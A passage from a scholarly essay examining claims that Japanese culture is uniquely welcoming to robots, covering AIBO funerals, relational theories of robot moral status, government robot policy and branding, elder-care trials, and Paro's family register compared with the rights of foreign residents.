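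White attended the sixth, in the spring of 2018. The 109 robots stood on a three-tiered altar covered in white linen, before an audience of about fifty. Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra to comfort the robots' spirits, then went along the row with his prayer beads to free the spirits from their mechanical bodies. He read a prayer he had written and talked about what robots can teach people about life. At the end, a small humanoid robot, Palro, recited a sutra, accompanied by two robot dogs. A-FUN's employees, who outnumbered the owners, then packed the AIBOs into boxes and sent them off for spare parts.

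White and Katsuno report that many owners felt their AIBO had its own personality, spirit or heart, and Ōi's prayer includes the line "There is no difference between inanimate and animate objects". It is natural to interpret this as belief in a soul. Ōi told White and Katsuno that his teachers had taught him that everything has consciousness, but he had never understood this until he felt it with AIBO. He also thinks that a sensibility particular to the Japanese can save civilisation, so he accepts much of the cultural essentialism under debate.

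But Ōi's prayer ends by addressing AIBO and "the spirit seemingly within the machine". White and Katsuno chose "seemingly" because the Japanese phrase leaves open whether AIBO has a spirit. They also write that Ōi understood AIBO as a simulation of life. If he reached his view only after much study and with the help of a Sony product, it is unlikely to be a belief that everyone in Japan absorbs in childhood. He told White and Katsuno that no other priest held a ceremony like his.

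The services may instead express gratitude, an interpretation that fits the older custom better. They are called *kuyō* in Japanese, a translation of a Sanskrit term for bringing offerings. People have held them for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period. Green Shinto mentions modern ones for kitchen knives, medical syringes, pens and factory machinery, and explains them as a way to thank the objects. A shrine near Tokyo's old Tsukiji fish market has stone monuments to the fish, clams, eggs and seaweed sold there. If a memorial were enough to show that people regard something as a moral patient, they would regard syringes and seaweed as moral patients too. Someone could accept that, but moral status would then require little more than being given a respectful farewell.

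It is also unclear whom the thanks are for. In *Mortuary Rites for Inanimate Objects*, Kretschmer (2000) noted that little was known about why people took part in the needle memorials. One of her examples is the artist Chikuden, whose brushes deserved special attention once they wore out because they were an extension of his body and held his creative energy. In honouring them he was honouring something of himself, much as Kitano located a tool's spirit in its bond with its owner.

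Dolls may be the closest precedent for AIBO, because they too have faces and a place in the family. White and Katsuno mention "bride dolls", which families sometimes offer after losing a young or unborn child, and dolls that act as a substitute body to protect a baby from harm. Gygi (2018), in *Things that Believe*, argues that memorial rites for dolls give people a sense of closure because they have done the correct thing. The rites do not address what anyone believes about dolls, so a grieving mother can leave a doll with a priest without deciding whether it has a soul. Allegra Lab's *Heritage out of Control* describes these rites as a way to show respect for the life of objects and also to clear them out of the house.

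White and Katsuno themselves emphasise play. They argue that people who enjoy AIBO leave open whether it is alive because they like holding both answers at once. Ōi explained the services to them by referring to Mother Goose, the Beatles and *Homo Ludens*, the historian Johan Huizinga's book on play. Matsunaga, a technology consultant, said he believes that his possessions have spirits "because I want to think so". This is an honest account of his belief but a poor basis for moral status, because if the spirit depends on what he wants, he could end it by wanting something else.

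"Play" may describe the organisers better than the mourners. White and Katsuno concentrate on Ōi, a well-read and very funny priest, and they call the scene marginal. An owner who had just given up a robot dog she had kept for fifteen years could have found the funeral much less amusing.

Publicity also played some part. According to Norimatsu, the ceremonies helped his company succeed and contributed to Sony's decision to bring AIBO back in 2018. The temple receives donations, but Norimatsu and Ōi firmly deny that money drives the services, and Ōi has scolded other researchers for misunderstanding this. Reider thinks priests' income from memorial services was probably one incentive for writing the *tsukumogami* tale, and White and Katsuno cite scholars who connect the growth of such services in the late twentieth century with temples' declining revenue. None of this makes the mourners insincere,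 since people also grieve at funerals arranged by paid undertakers.

These interpretations do not exclude one another, and different people in the room probably had different reasons for coming. But none of them settles whether the participants thought that AIBO could be wronged. The memorial services come at the end of a robot's life, when it can no longer be treated well or badly in most of the ways that matter. A better way to find out would be to ask owners whether Sony let down its customers or the dogs when it stopped repairs. White and Katsuno describe distress among customers, which fits either answer. An interviewer could also ask whether it would be wrong to take apart a working AIBO that nobody wanted, or to leave one switched off in a cupboard for a year.

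### From attitude to status

Suppose that the answers came back strongly in the robots' favour, and that a large community sincerely held that people can wrong an AIBO. Someone who wanted to get from there to the fourth claim, that others should accept robots as possible moral patients, would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. This community holds that people can wrong robots.
2. If a community holds that people can wrong a thing, then they can.
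3. So people can wrong robots.
4. If people can wrong robots in one community, they can wrong robots everywhere.
5. So people everywhere should accept that robots can be moral patients.

The argument depends on its second and fourth steps. On the most common philosophical view, moral status depends on some inner property of the being. Many philosophers say this property is sentience, because a being that can suffer has something at stake in how others treat it. If they are right, the second step is false, because communities can be mistaken about sentience. Some seventeenth-century followers of Descartes believed that animals were machines without feeling, but the dogs they cut open still suffered. A community could make the opposite mistake about a robot, and its members might sincerely mourn a machine that had never felt anything and so had lost nothing.

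A more modest defender might drop the second step and say that a community's view is evidence. People who have lived with AIBOs for years may have noticed something that a philosopher who hasn't would miss, just as dog owners know things about dogs. This is reasonable in general, but it works less well for AIBO because the robot was designed to seem alive. According to White and Katsuno, Sony's engineers aimed for *seimeikan*, a "sense of life", and wanted the robot to be surprising and charming. They gave it a model of basic emotions and four stages of development, from infancy to adulthood. They also rewrote Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics so that AIBO would love its owners but sometimes say nasty things to them. Owners would have sensed a personality in a robot designed this way whether or not it felt anything, so their impression is weak evidence that it did. The same problem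 applies to the children who attributed feelings to Robovie, since hidden human operators controlled much of what it did.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Kureha cites, goes further and argues that it is unethical to develop robots that give people the illusion of being loved. That seems too harsh for owners like Matsunaga, who know what they are doing. But the objection is fair where a maker profits from that illusion. The British robot principles warn that manufacturers might claim a robot has needs or desires that cost its user unreasonable amounts of money.

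Okuno conceded that people who feel loved by a pet robot are deceiving themselves, but argued that people who feel loved by a dog or cat are doing the same, since nobody can observe a dog's mind either. Kureha replies that researchers in comparative psychology and animal behaviour have developed methods for studying animal minds and have learned a good deal from them. This seems right. Nobody can be certain about a dog's feelings, but the evidence for them is better than the evidence for AIBO's. A dog has a nervous system much like a human one, and its reactions to injury share an evolutionary origin with human pain.

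### The relational view

The best defence of the third claim is that people need not discover a being's inner properties before deciding how to treat it. Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology, argued in *Robot Rights?* (2010) and in his book *Growing Moral Relations* (2012) that moral status arises from relations. How a dog or a robot appears to someone always depends on language, habits, technology and ways of living together, and Coeckelbergh thinks that its moral standing cannot be separated from these. Gunkel reaches a similar position by drawing on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another being confronts us with a demand for a response before we have worked out what it is.

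If this is right, Japanese practices could help give robots moral standing as well as provide evidence about them. An owner would contribute to a robot's standing by naming it, looking after it for years and taking it to a priest. Whether AIBO "really" has a soul would then matter much less, and so would Ōi's qualifier "seemingly".

This view has some merit. Philosophers who look for an inner property that decides moral status have not agreed on what it is, and they have no sure way to detect it from outside. People in power have also abused such criteria, for instance by denying that women or enslaved people were fully rational. The view also fits some of ordinary moral life. Parents pick up a newborn without first checking whether it is conscious. Most people think it wrong to mutilate a corpse, even though it feels nothing, and what counts as mutilation depends heavily on the customs of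 the people who loved the dead person. Social practices create some kinds of status, such as being married or being a citizen, so it isn't absurd to think that they might also create moral status.

The view becomes much harder to apply when people disagree about a robot. In 2015 a Canadian research team sent a robot called hitchBOT to hitchhike across the United States. It relied on strangers for rides until somebody in Philadelphia tore off its head and arms. A relational theorist who thinks the vandal wronged hitchBOT has to explain why the drivers' relation to it counts and the vandal's does not.

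Letting the majority decide whether robots have moral status would count against them even in Japan, because the Japanese participants in the experiment by Komatsu and colleagues disagreed, on average, that robots can feel anything. Taking the word of those closest to the robot would give moral status to an AIBO with a devoted owner but not to an identical one in a warehouse. The owner could also end her robot's moral status by losing interest in it. Under the same rule, a stray dog with no human companion would count for less than a pet, although the stray suffers just as much.

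The relational theorist could reply that possible relations also matter, so the warehouse AIBO and the stray dog deserve consideration now because either could become somebody's companion. But then something about the AIBO and the dog has to explain why people can form such relations with them and not with a brick. The Norwegian scholar Henrik Skaug Sætra made this objection in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (2021), arguing that the relational approach is indirectly based on properties. He also objected that it puts human beings back at the centre, since robots count only if humans relate to them in the right way. This is awkward for anyone who turned to Japanese animism to get away from human-centred ethics.

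A more serious worry is that if communal practices can give moral status, they may also be able to take it away. Slaveholding societies treated enslaved people as property, in law and in daily life. If communal practice made moral status, enslaved people in such a society would have had little of it, and their owners could not have wronged them very much. No defender of the relational view accepts this. Gunkel replies that, on his reading of Levinas, the enslaved person's face makes a demand on the slaveholder whether or not the slaveholder's society recognises it. The relational view therefore condemns slavery as a refusal to respond to that demand.

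The reply handles the case of the enslaved person, but it weakens the argument about robots. If a demand can exist even when a whole society ignores it, social practice does not create it. By the same reasoning, a whole society could respond to a demand that nobody is making. Someone still has to determine whether an AIBO makes a demand or only appears to, and the owners' affection cannot settle this, because a robot designed to seem alive would produce affection either way. Gunkel might answer that he rejects the distinction between making a demand and appearing to make one. But then it is hard to see what protects a person whose neighbours are unmoved by her appearance.

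A mixed view holds that any being that can suffer has moral status, whatever others think of it, and that relationships can add to that status or give status to beings that would otherwise have none. A being that can suffer therefore could not lose its moral status by being unpopular. But a robot that feels nothing could get moral status only from relationships, and it is doubtful that relationships alone can create it. A stranger clearing an attic might smash an AIBO for fun after the last person who remembered it has died. If this wrongs nobody, then smashing it earlier would have been wrong because of its owner's attachment to it, as with a wedding ring or a box of letters. A defender of the mixed view can insist that the AIBO itself has been wronged, but would need to explain what it lost.

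The attachment of owners still gives other people reasons to act. A visitor to Ōi's temple should not kick the robots on the altar, even if they have no inner life, because she would wrong the people who brought them. Loyalty to something that has mattered in their lives can explain most of what is admirable in how AIBO's owners behave, and outsiders should respect that loyalty whether or not they share the owners' beliefs.

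The relational view also fails to support the fourth step of the argument, from one community to everyone else. If practices in Japan helped to give robots moral status, they would do so only where those practices exist. Someone in Leeds who uses a robot vacuum cleaner and feels nothing for it has no such relation to it, so the view gives her no reason to think she can wrong it. If moral status instead depends on an inner property such as sentience, a sentient robot would be a moral patient in both Leeds and Osaka. But its sentience would then be the reason to treat it well, and a Japanese tradition of seeing spirit in things would be at most a hint about where to look for sentience. The fourth step needs a status that practices create and that holds everywhere, and neither view of moral status provides one.

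## How state and industry used the story

Surveys give little support to the idea that the Japanese love robots, yet engineers, journalists and philosophers keep repeating it. Many critics argue that the idea persists because it helps Japanese ministries and companies sell robots by making a new product look like an old custom. If robots already belong to Japanese culture, there seems to be less need to ask nurses, patients and families whether they want them.

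Critics who argue that state and industry used the story have to show that officials or companies promoted it, that it served their interests, and that it affected policy or public opinion. They also have to specify which story they mean. An official who says that Japan needs robots because its population is ageing is not promoting the myth of a robot-loving culture unless the official adds that Japanese tradition makes people welcome robots. In the animist version of the myth, the cause is specifically Shinto or Buddhism.

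State and industry both had an interest in the story. In *Robots of the Rising Sun* (The American Interest, 2010), Shigeki Sugano, a roboticist at Waseda University in Tokyo, predicted that companion robots would be the next big industry after cars and computers. He expected demand from the whole developed world, since other rich countries are ageing too. According to Berthin's *Touch Future x ROBOT* (2014), the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) provided developers of social robots with half of their financing. The industry also had foreign rivals. The Japan Robot Association (JARA) conceded in its *Summary Report on Technology Strategy* (2001) that the United States and Europe had advanced robots for space, disaster prevention and medicine, and that American software was clearly better.

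### The Aichi Expo

Aichi Prefecture, the centre of Japan's car industry, hosted the World Expo from March to September 2005. More than 22 million people came and saw about a hundred robots cleaning, giving directions, guarding the site and looking after children. METI was planning to turn "partner robots" for the general public into a growth industry, and the Expo gave it a large field test. JARA and a government technology agency wrote safety guidelines for the event because they feared an accident would hold back the spread of robots into everyday life.

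The organisers displayed *karakuri ningyō*, mechanical dolls from the Edo period, at the entrance to the Robot Pavilion as forerunners of modern robots. Selma Šabanović's *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (2014) treats this ancestry as an invented tradition. She visited the Expo and draws on historians who found that the dolls had fallen into relative obscurity before the 1960s. People then brought them up again to answer the charge that Japan had taken its technology from abroad.

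The dolls still have this role. In *Japan's Robots*, an article on nippon.com, a speaker says Japan's journey to becoming a pioneer in robotics began with an Edo-period manual by Hosokawa. The speaker adds that the manual's detailed explanations made it possible to revive the devices in modern times. But if the devices had to be revived, the craft did not lead steadily to the robot.

The Expo is the best evidence that the state promoted a story of cultural continuity. Its publicity described a place where ancient tradition had already combined technology and culture in everyday life. Šabanović objects that the displays did not openly mention the social and ecological upheaval that came with Japan's industrialisation.

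It is weaker evidence that anybody was promoting animism. People can admire a clockwork doll as a feat of engineering without thinking it has a soul. European craftsmen also built famous automata in the eighteenth century, so the dolls can't explain why Japanese people would feel differently about robots from anyone else.

### The Inobe family and its robot

Three days after becoming prime minister in September 2006, Shinzo Abe asked his innovation minister, Sanae Takaichi, for a long-term strategy reaching to 2025. The first result was the Innovation 25 Strategy Council's interim report, *「イノベーション25」中間とりまとめ* (2007). Between the minister's preface and the policy chapters, the report tells a story about one day in the life of an imaginary family, the Inobes. The council's chair, Kurokawa, admitted in *Interim report of “Innovation 25”* that this was unusual for such a report.

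The family consists of six people and a robot. The character list describes the robot, Inobē, as a five-year-old "younger brother", followed by a question mark. It is about the size of a primary-school child, and the father named it after the word "innovation". On 5 February 2025 the mother finishes teleworking and asks it about the housework. It has cleaned everywhere except her study, has everyone's expected return times, and will get the bath ready at about six. At seven the "family of five" has dinner. Because the daughter is at school in Beijing, that number includes the five people at home but not the robot.

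The story contains no kami, spirits or shrines. Many of the neighbours lease their household robots, which would be strange if the robots had souls. The story's national pride is in manufacturing. The grandfather, who used to run a small company, visits schools to teach children how wonderful Japanese *monozukuri* ("making things") is.

In her preface, Takaichi warned that the plan might require a great change in Japanese values, rather than arguing that Japanese culture was ready for this future. She noted that people had described Japanese society as a "culture of jealousy" with too much conformity. The Innovation 25 Strategy Council (2007) likewise said in its English summary that innovation would challenge value systems the Japanese had long cultivated. It listed advanced nursing robots, regenerative medicine and treatments for Alzheimer's disease as ways to reduce the number of bedridden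 patients and ease the burden on carers.

A critic could fairly answer that a story doesn't need to give reasons. According to Leonardo's *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, Robertson thinks Innovation 25 aimed to make the robot seem a natural member of the family, and so to secure a Japanese idea of family and nation. On this reading, the story of the Inobes promoted an image of Japanese people at ease with robots, which readers could accept without any theory about religion. This seems plausible, but it makes Innovation 25 much better evidence for the charge of promoting a robot-friendly Japan than for the charge of promoting techno-animism.

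### The reasons that officials gave

In January 2007, a month before the Inobes appeared, the English-language magazine *Japan Spotlight* published several articles on robots. Takahashi (2007), who directed METI's industrial machinery division, presented the ministry's view. He gave three reasons for supporting robots, none of them cultural: they could become a growth industry like cars and computers, Japan had excellent makers of parts, and the country was running short of workers. He thought earlier policy had paid too little attention to what the market needed, and added that there was no sense in discussing the safety of robots too useless for anyone to buy.

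In the same issue, in *Robots As Home Electric Appliances* (2007), the electronics company Matsushita argued that household robots must be practical above all else. One of its successes was an air conditioner with a built-in cleaning robot. A foreign journalist, Tim Hornyak, gave the cultural explanation in *Robotopia Rising* (2007), attributing Japan's lead to practical needs and "a deep cultural passion". The cultural explanation thus appeared in a magazine for foreign readers, but the official in charge of the policy did not use it.

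Abe's second government took up robots again in 2015, when the Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization published its *New Robot Strategy*. The strategy called Japan a "robotics superpower", citing its share of about half the world market for industrial robots in 2012, but warned that it could lose that position. The United States had begun a national robotics programme in 2011, China had installed more robots than Japan in 2013, and the European Union had launched a €2.8 billion programme with industry in 2014. The strategy also warned that Japan could lose in business even if its craftsmanship was superior.

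The strategy's opening chapter calls for a "robot barrier-free society", in which people of all ages work with robots every day. It predicts that people will appreciate robots more deeply once they have used them in hospitals and nursing homes. Planning for this suggests that officials did not take a love of robots for granted.

Later programmes have a more universal tone. "Society 5.0", a government slogan since 2016, presents the coming age of data and robots as the fifth stage of human history, after hunting, farming, industry and information. The Moonshot programme, which the Cabinet Office set up to fund ambitious research, aims for robots that learn and act alongside people by 2050. Sugano, who had predicted the boom in companion robots, leads a Moonshot project to give each person one robot for life. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's progress report on the robot's body describes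 soft joints, soft skin and circulating fluids that let the machine repair itself.

The same project treats acceptance as something to investigate. The agency's report on practical use describes regional and cultural differences as an international problem and lists four tasks: comparing countries by survey, writing principles for development, applying them in design, and producing a toolkit that teaches users how to live with smart robots. The researchers are working with universities including Cambridge and Stanford. This plan makes sense for selling robots worldwide, but it would fit poorly with the belief that only the Japanese can welcome them.

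Expo 2025 in Osaka partly returned to the mood of Aichi. Hiroshi Ishiguro's pavilion, "Future of Life", depicted humans merging with technology over the next thousand years. Gray reports that he called his concept for these future humans "Mahoroba", an old Japanese word for a splendid place. The name makes the distant future sound ancient and Japanese, much as the dolls made the robots seem in 2005.

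### How engineers put culture into robots

Government documents can't show what happens in a laboratory, where Šabanović did most of her research. Her main idea is "repeated assembly". Engineers take ideas they consider typical of their culture, such as ideas about craft or the mind, and build them into a machine. The machine changes those ideas, and people carry the changed version into the next machine. On this account, people keep putting culture together in new ways, so it isn't a fixed cause that existed before the technology.

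The robot seal Paro has been presented as a product of local craft. In 2012 its designer, Takanori Shibata, took Šabanović around his home city of Nanto, where he showed her papermakers and woodcarvers and compared local people's respect for an expensive carving with their appreciation of Paro. The factory stands on the site of an old silk plant, and workers there trim each seal's fur by hand, so no two look quite alike. But many of Paro's more than 200 parts come from companies around the world, and an automated process produces the microcontrollers. Shibata developed Paro at a national institute in Tsukuba and spent time as a visiting scholar at MIT and the University of Zurich. The story of the seal from Nanto, which includes a birth certificate in the style of a family register, leaves out these other places.

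The comparison with craft is also a good way to sell Paro, which cost about $6,000 in the United States. A buyer who sees it as a carving rather than a toy may find that price reasonable. Shibata may both believe the comparison and profit from it.

Money was tighter for HRP-2, a humanoid from the Tsukuba institute that performed a folk dance called the *aizu bandaisan*. Its developers wrote that robots could preserve such traditions forever, even if no human dancers remained. In interviews they were more practical, explaining that they had spent two years building the robot and six years looking for a commercial use with industrial partners. The partners suggested operating machinery and caring for hospital patients, but customers weren't interested. Then a group of country hotels offered to buy the dancing robot as an attraction. The dance strained the robot, which sometimes fell over, but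 it gave the engineers something to show while they worked on a more useful one.

Culture also affected HRP-2's appearance. The team considered copying Astro Boy, a friendly robot from Japanese fiction, but turned instead to Yutaka Izubuchi, who had worked on *Patlabor*, an animated series about robots that do municipal and industrial jobs. They did so mainly because Astro Boy's slim, round body left too little room for the parts, but they also feared that the public would object to putting a boy to work. This is some of Šabanović's best evidence that a cultural image influenced a real design.

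The animist story itself appears in her third case, "kansei robotics" at Waseda. *Kansei* means something like sensibility. The engineers wanted robots to act on feelings and values as well as logic, and gave them what they called a *kokoro* function. A robot with this function would avoid an obstacle because of what the obstacle meant to it, based on its past experience. When the team designed a robot violinist, measuring a human player's movements was not enough to produce expressive playing. The engineers thought they had captured that expressiveness only after they added listeners' comments to the data.

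One Waseda professor described presenting this work at an artificial intelligence conference, where a European told the team they were wrong to think of the mind as *kokoro*. The professor attributed the disagreement to animism, saying it makes it easy for people in Japan, China and Korea to imagine a mind in a stone or a machine. Šabanović points out that engineers who argue this way leave out American work on emotional robots, such as Cynthia Breazeal's Kismet. This omission made an international research topic look regional and gave the engineers an answer to foreign critics.

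The evidence has limits, most of which Šabanović acknowledges. She spent four months in Japan in 2005, mainly in the Paro laboratory, and visited sixteen other laboratories to interview twenty-five researchers. They spoke English with her and knew she was comparing Japan with the United States, which encouraged them to explain what was Japanese about their work. But she did not ask them about culture, and she found the same themes in what they wrote for other readers. She has also worked with Shibata since then. She chose her three cases because she had the most material on them, so they show how some engineers use culture, but not how common this is.

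It is also hard to think of a robot that would count against "repeated assembly", because under this theory engineers assemble culture whether they copy a tradition or change it. The idea is more useful as a reminder to look for the people who connect a machine with a tradition, and to ask what they gain.

### A national history for robots

In *The making of national robot history in Japan*, Kovacic (2018) argues that companies and government bodies have given robots a "lineage" of Japanese ancestors, and that rituals and public sites help make it familiar. She connects this lineage with *monozukuri* and with the *nihonjinron* literature on Japanese uniqueness. The Inobe grandfather's lessons fit her account well, because they teach children to see high technology as continuing a national craft.

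Šabanović mentions a 2007 exhibition at the National Museum of Nature and Science in Tokyo that placed mechanical dolls, animation and the latest robots side by side. Mitsubishi named its household robot Wakamaru after a famous twelfth-century general and gave it a shape that recalls a samurai in formal dress.

A history of Japanese robots that included the 1930s would be less reassuring. Šabanović cites the historian Kenji Ito, who found that popular images from that decade showed threatening machines arriving from abroad. If an ancient sense of kinship with objects made the Japanese friendly to robots, it should have made them friendly to these machines too. Even if people feared the foreigners rather than the machines, their attitudes to robots would have depended more on politics than on animism.

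But the prewar record was mixed. The historian Yulia Frumer has studied Gakutensoku, a friendly artificial man that the biologist Makoto Nishimura built in the late 1920s. Nishimura had studied at Columbia University in New York and was interested in evolution and mutual aid. One friendly robot and a number of menacing ones don't establish a national attitude, and a historian could present either kind as the tradition by leaving out the other.

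This selection can also be seen as nation branding, marketing a country much as a company markets a product. The anthropologist Hirofumi Katsuno took this approach in "Branding Humanoid Japan", a chapter in Kirsch, Martinez and White's *Assembling Japan* (2016). Branding can explain support for robots that hardly anyone buys, because a humanoid that loses money may still advertise the country that made it.

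Some official choices do look like advertising. Berthin notes that the science chapter of the government's *Statistical Handbook of Japan 2011* opened with a photograph of RIBA, a white robot bear, lifting a person beside what appeared to be a hospital bed. Japan House, a public-relations project of the foreign ministry, tells foreign readers that tradition of course influences the Japanese view of humanoids. CoFesta's *2025国際ロボット展* lists the International Robot Exhibition as an official event of the government's festival of media and entertainment. Six ministries supported the exhibition, which drew a record 156,110 visitors in December 2025. Most of it was an ordinary trade fair, though, and going there to buy a factory robot does not mean taking part in a myth.

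### Gender and family

Critics worry that people who accept the robot as part of Japanese culture may also accept traditional ideas about gender. Robertson argues in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* that Japanese engineers and officials imagine and build robots in ways that reinforce conventional roles for men and women. She calls this "retro-tech", meaning advanced technology that serves traditionalism. According to Wenger's summary of the argument in *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2021), male engineers tend to misunderstand gender and so reinforce the idea that housework belongs to women. Even robots that their makers call neutral almost always have a body that people read as male or female.

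Robertson uses the Inobe family as an example, and the original text partly supports her. Three generations live together. The mother discusses the cleaning and the bath with the robot, and she has asked the grandmother, not a man, to buy the food. The robot makes this arrangement more comfortable but doesn't change who is in charge of the house.

But the text is less conservative than the summaries suggest. The mother has kept her job for more than twenty-five years, through two births. The father shares the cooking with the two women and makes dinner that evening, though the grandfather does not cook. At the father's company, a young researcher and her husband take turns looking after their baby. Robertson also had an illustrated version, and its pictures may show more traditional roles. The imaginary household is a small part of her evidence, which comes from a decade of fieldwork and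 archival research on real robots and the people who made them.

Kureha uses Robertson's findings to question the praise of techno-animism. Someone who admires a household robot as an expression of Japanese harmony may overlook that it has the manners of an ideal housewife. If the design counts as "Japanese culture", a woman who objects to it can seem to be objecting to her own culture. This criticism applies whatever the engineers intended. It also applies outside Japan, where companies have often given digital assistants female voices, so it would be unfair to treat such designs as a Japanese failing.

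### What happened in care homes

Robots have been used far less in elder care than their promoters promised. Shin Nakayama's 2009 best-seller was titled *Robots Will Rescue Japan!* The anthropologist James Wright answered with *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), based on fieldwork in a Kanagawa nursing home that tried out three machines. Staff soon gave up on Hug, a lifting robot, because wheeling it between rooms took time they would rather have spent with residents. Pepper, a humanoid robot, led exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements to get residents to join in.

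Paro was more popular, but it also made work for staff. One resident tried to take off its fur, and another became so attached to it that she would not eat or go to bed without it, so staff had to monitor them both. Wright found that the robots took staff time away from residents. He studied only one home, and later machines may do better. But progress also seems slow nationally. In a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions, only about 10 per cent said they had introduced any care robot.

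This doesn't show that the residents or staff disliked robots, and it suggests that dislike was not the main problem. The care workers judged the machines by whether they helped, as Takahashi had expected users to do in 2007. A belief in spirits would not have reduced the time it took to move Hug.

*Staging the Robot* explains part of the gap from the engineers' side. It draws on fourteen months of fieldwork in robotics laboratories in Japan and Britain in 2022 and 2023. It argues that the state, industry, media and universities present care robots as already safe, reliable and efficient, while often overlooking the people who are supposed to use them. The article calls for users to take part in the design, which in Kanagawa could have allowed staff to tell the designers about the corridors.

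Berthin found a deeper disagreement when he compared robot laboratories with a centre for independent living run by and for disabled people. The engineers saw a disabled body as a problem that a robot might solve, while the disabled activists thought the problem lay in society and the buildings around them. Both groups were Japanese, so a story about how "the Japanese" feel about robots leaves out their disagreement.

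Even devoted robot owners in Japan are unsure that others share their feelings. Tomomi Ota, who has lived with a Pepper robot since 2014, founded the grassroots scheme Robot Friendly in 2020. It gives shops and cafés a blue sticker to show that customers may bring a robot. Gray explains that owners had hesitated to take their robots out because they didn't know whether they would be welcome or whether other customers would complain.

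### Whether the story had any effect

Gray's main objection is that critics try to debunk engineers' talk of culture. She thinks scholars should take it seriously as a commitment the engineers act on. This is a fair correction to any account in which engineers cynically recite a myth. The Waseda professor who defended *kokoro* in front of a sceptical audience had little to gain by pretending. But a sincere belief can still be false, and it can still be useful to a ministry, so critics don't need to show that anybody was lying.

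Another difficulty is that some of the most famous engineers reject the story. Frumer interviewed Ishiguro in Osaka in 2017 and reports that he shuddered when she mentioned the word "culture". He and Masahiro Mori, the roboticist who wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, dismissed the connection with Shinto as populist nonsense. Frumer had seen many references to Buddhist philosophy in Japanese roboticists' writings but none to Shinto animism. She must have missed some, because Kureha's collection includes Minoru Asada's remark about souls in desks and cups. Still, the story was never the official doctrine of Japanese robotics, since Ishiguro, Mori and METI's own director did not need it. Ishiguro later designed the "Mahoroba" pavilion, supplying the state with cultural images despite his dislike of cultural explanations.

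The critics' argument is weakest on whether the promotion changed public attitudes. Promotion doesn't prove influence. If the aim was to make the Japanese public love robots, the surveys suggest that it failed. In the 2026 comparison with Germany, Japanese respondents found a cleaning robot more threatening than German respondents did. Decades of friendly publicity may have contributed to greater moral concern for robots in Japan, but *Astro Boy* could equally have done so, and nobody has separated the two effects. Surveying people before and after they visited a robot pavilion would have been a first step towards measuring the effect of publicity.

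Policy probably did not depend on the story either. Officials had other reasons to fund robots, above all ageing and foreign competition, which would have applied in a country with no belief in kami. The United States, the European Union and China spent heavily on robots without claiming an ancient bond with them. The story may have had more influence on which robots got money. Stories about companions and partners favour humanoids and robot pets over better hoists or self-cleaning air conditioners, and the humanoid HRP-2 lasted for years without a customer. Confirming this would require checking whether funding applications that appealed to culture did better than others.

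The story may have had its clearest effect abroad, where Gunkel and other philosophers took Paro's registration in Nanto as a sign of how Japanese culture regards robots. But the registration was also part of how Paro's Japanese inventor presented the product.

Other countries have national myths about technology too, and Japanese engineers borrow them. *Staging the Robot* opens at a 2022 robotics conference in Japan, where a prominent Japanese roboticist promised machines that would "completely transform society". To rouse an audience of more than 3,000, he quoted John F. Kennedy's speech about going to the Moon rather than appealing to Shinto or mechanical dolls. The Moonshot programme takes its name from the same American story. Critics are right to examine how Japanese institutions use the past to promote their visions of the future, but treating this as peculiarly Japanese would repeat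 the essentialist mistake.

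## Registering robots while excluding foreign residents

Gunkel and others took the family register given to Paro, a robot seal, as a sign that Japanese culture regards robots as more than tools. In a 2014 article on human rights and robot rights, and later in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, Jennifer Robertson pointed out that Japan withholds the same document from Koreans whose families have lived there for generations.

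She explained this by the robot's supposed nationality. Paro's register names a Japanese father, and Schroeder quotes her comment that its being a robot seems "less relevant" than its "ethnic-nationality". On this view, people welcome the robot because it counts as Japanese, so their welcome doesn't show that they are open to non-humans in general. Freethink's *In Japan, humanoid robots could soon become part of the family* summarizes this view: "Japanese nationalism encompasses robots, but not outsider humans."

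If Robertson is right, nationalism explains much of what the second of the four claims attributes to religion. She has not always separated the two, as her 2010 remarks about Shinto show. But when White, who studied the AIBO services, interviewed her about the book, she said that the religious outlook of individual roboticists did not seem to affect how they worked together. She put more weight on the state and the companies that pay for robots, and she thinks the robots embody their values.

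### Who has a family register

The *koseki* is Japan's family register. According to *The Robot Koseki* (Jones, 2019), an entry normally covers a married couple and their children with the same surname, and records births, marriages, divorces, adoptions and deaths. A marriage has no legal effect until the couple registers it. When an airliner crashed on its way to Matsuyama in 1966, the dead included twelve newlywed couples, none of whom had registered their marriages yet. They were not legally families, which reportedly complicated compensation talks.

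Only Japanese nationals have a koseki. A foreigner who marries a Japanese citizen appears as a note in the spouse's entry. Nationality passes mainly from parent to child, and anyone else has to naturalise, which means giving up other nationalities. Karl Jakob Krogness's *Jus Koseki* discusses Chikako Kashiwazaki's argument that Japan chose nationality by descent because it suited the register, where children join their parents' entry.

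The modern koseki dates from 1872, and Japan later used it to rank the subjects of its empire. Koreans and Taiwanese had separate registers, and people in the Korean register had fewer political rights and less freedom to move to Japan. When the peace treaty took effect in 1952, the Ministry of Justice ruled that everyone in the colonial registers had lost Japanese nationality. According to Jones, this included ethnic Japanese who had married into Korean or Taiwanese families, while Koreans and Taiwanese who had married into Japanese families kept their nationality.

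The 1952 rule complicates Robertson's phrase "ethnic-nationality", because officials went by paperwork rather than ancestry. But it also helps her argument, because if being Japanese depends partly on which family's page a person is listed on, a robot with a "father" fits the register's format quite easily.

Some Japanese people are missing from the register too. Jones cites an estimate that about 3,000 children born in Japan each year go unregistered, and some are still unregistered as adults.

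Foreign residents of Japan lack some legal rights that nationals have. The Japanese text of the constitution's chapter on rights refers to *kokumin*, or nationals, so the courts have had to decide how far each right extends to foreigners. In July 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that foreign residents, even permanent ones, have no legal right to public assistance, although local governments may still pay it.

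English-language accounts sometimes confuse the koseki, or family register, with the resident register, which records who lives at an address. Until 2012 the government kept foreigners in a separate system of alien registration. Since then, those who qualify have been in the same resident register as their Japanese neighbours. They include most people with permission to stay for more than three months and the "special permanent residents", mainly Koreans from the former colony and their descendants, according to a guide by Ota City (2024), a ward of Tokyo. When Robertson published her article, her contrast still held for the family register but no longer for the resident register.

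### What Nanto City gave Paro

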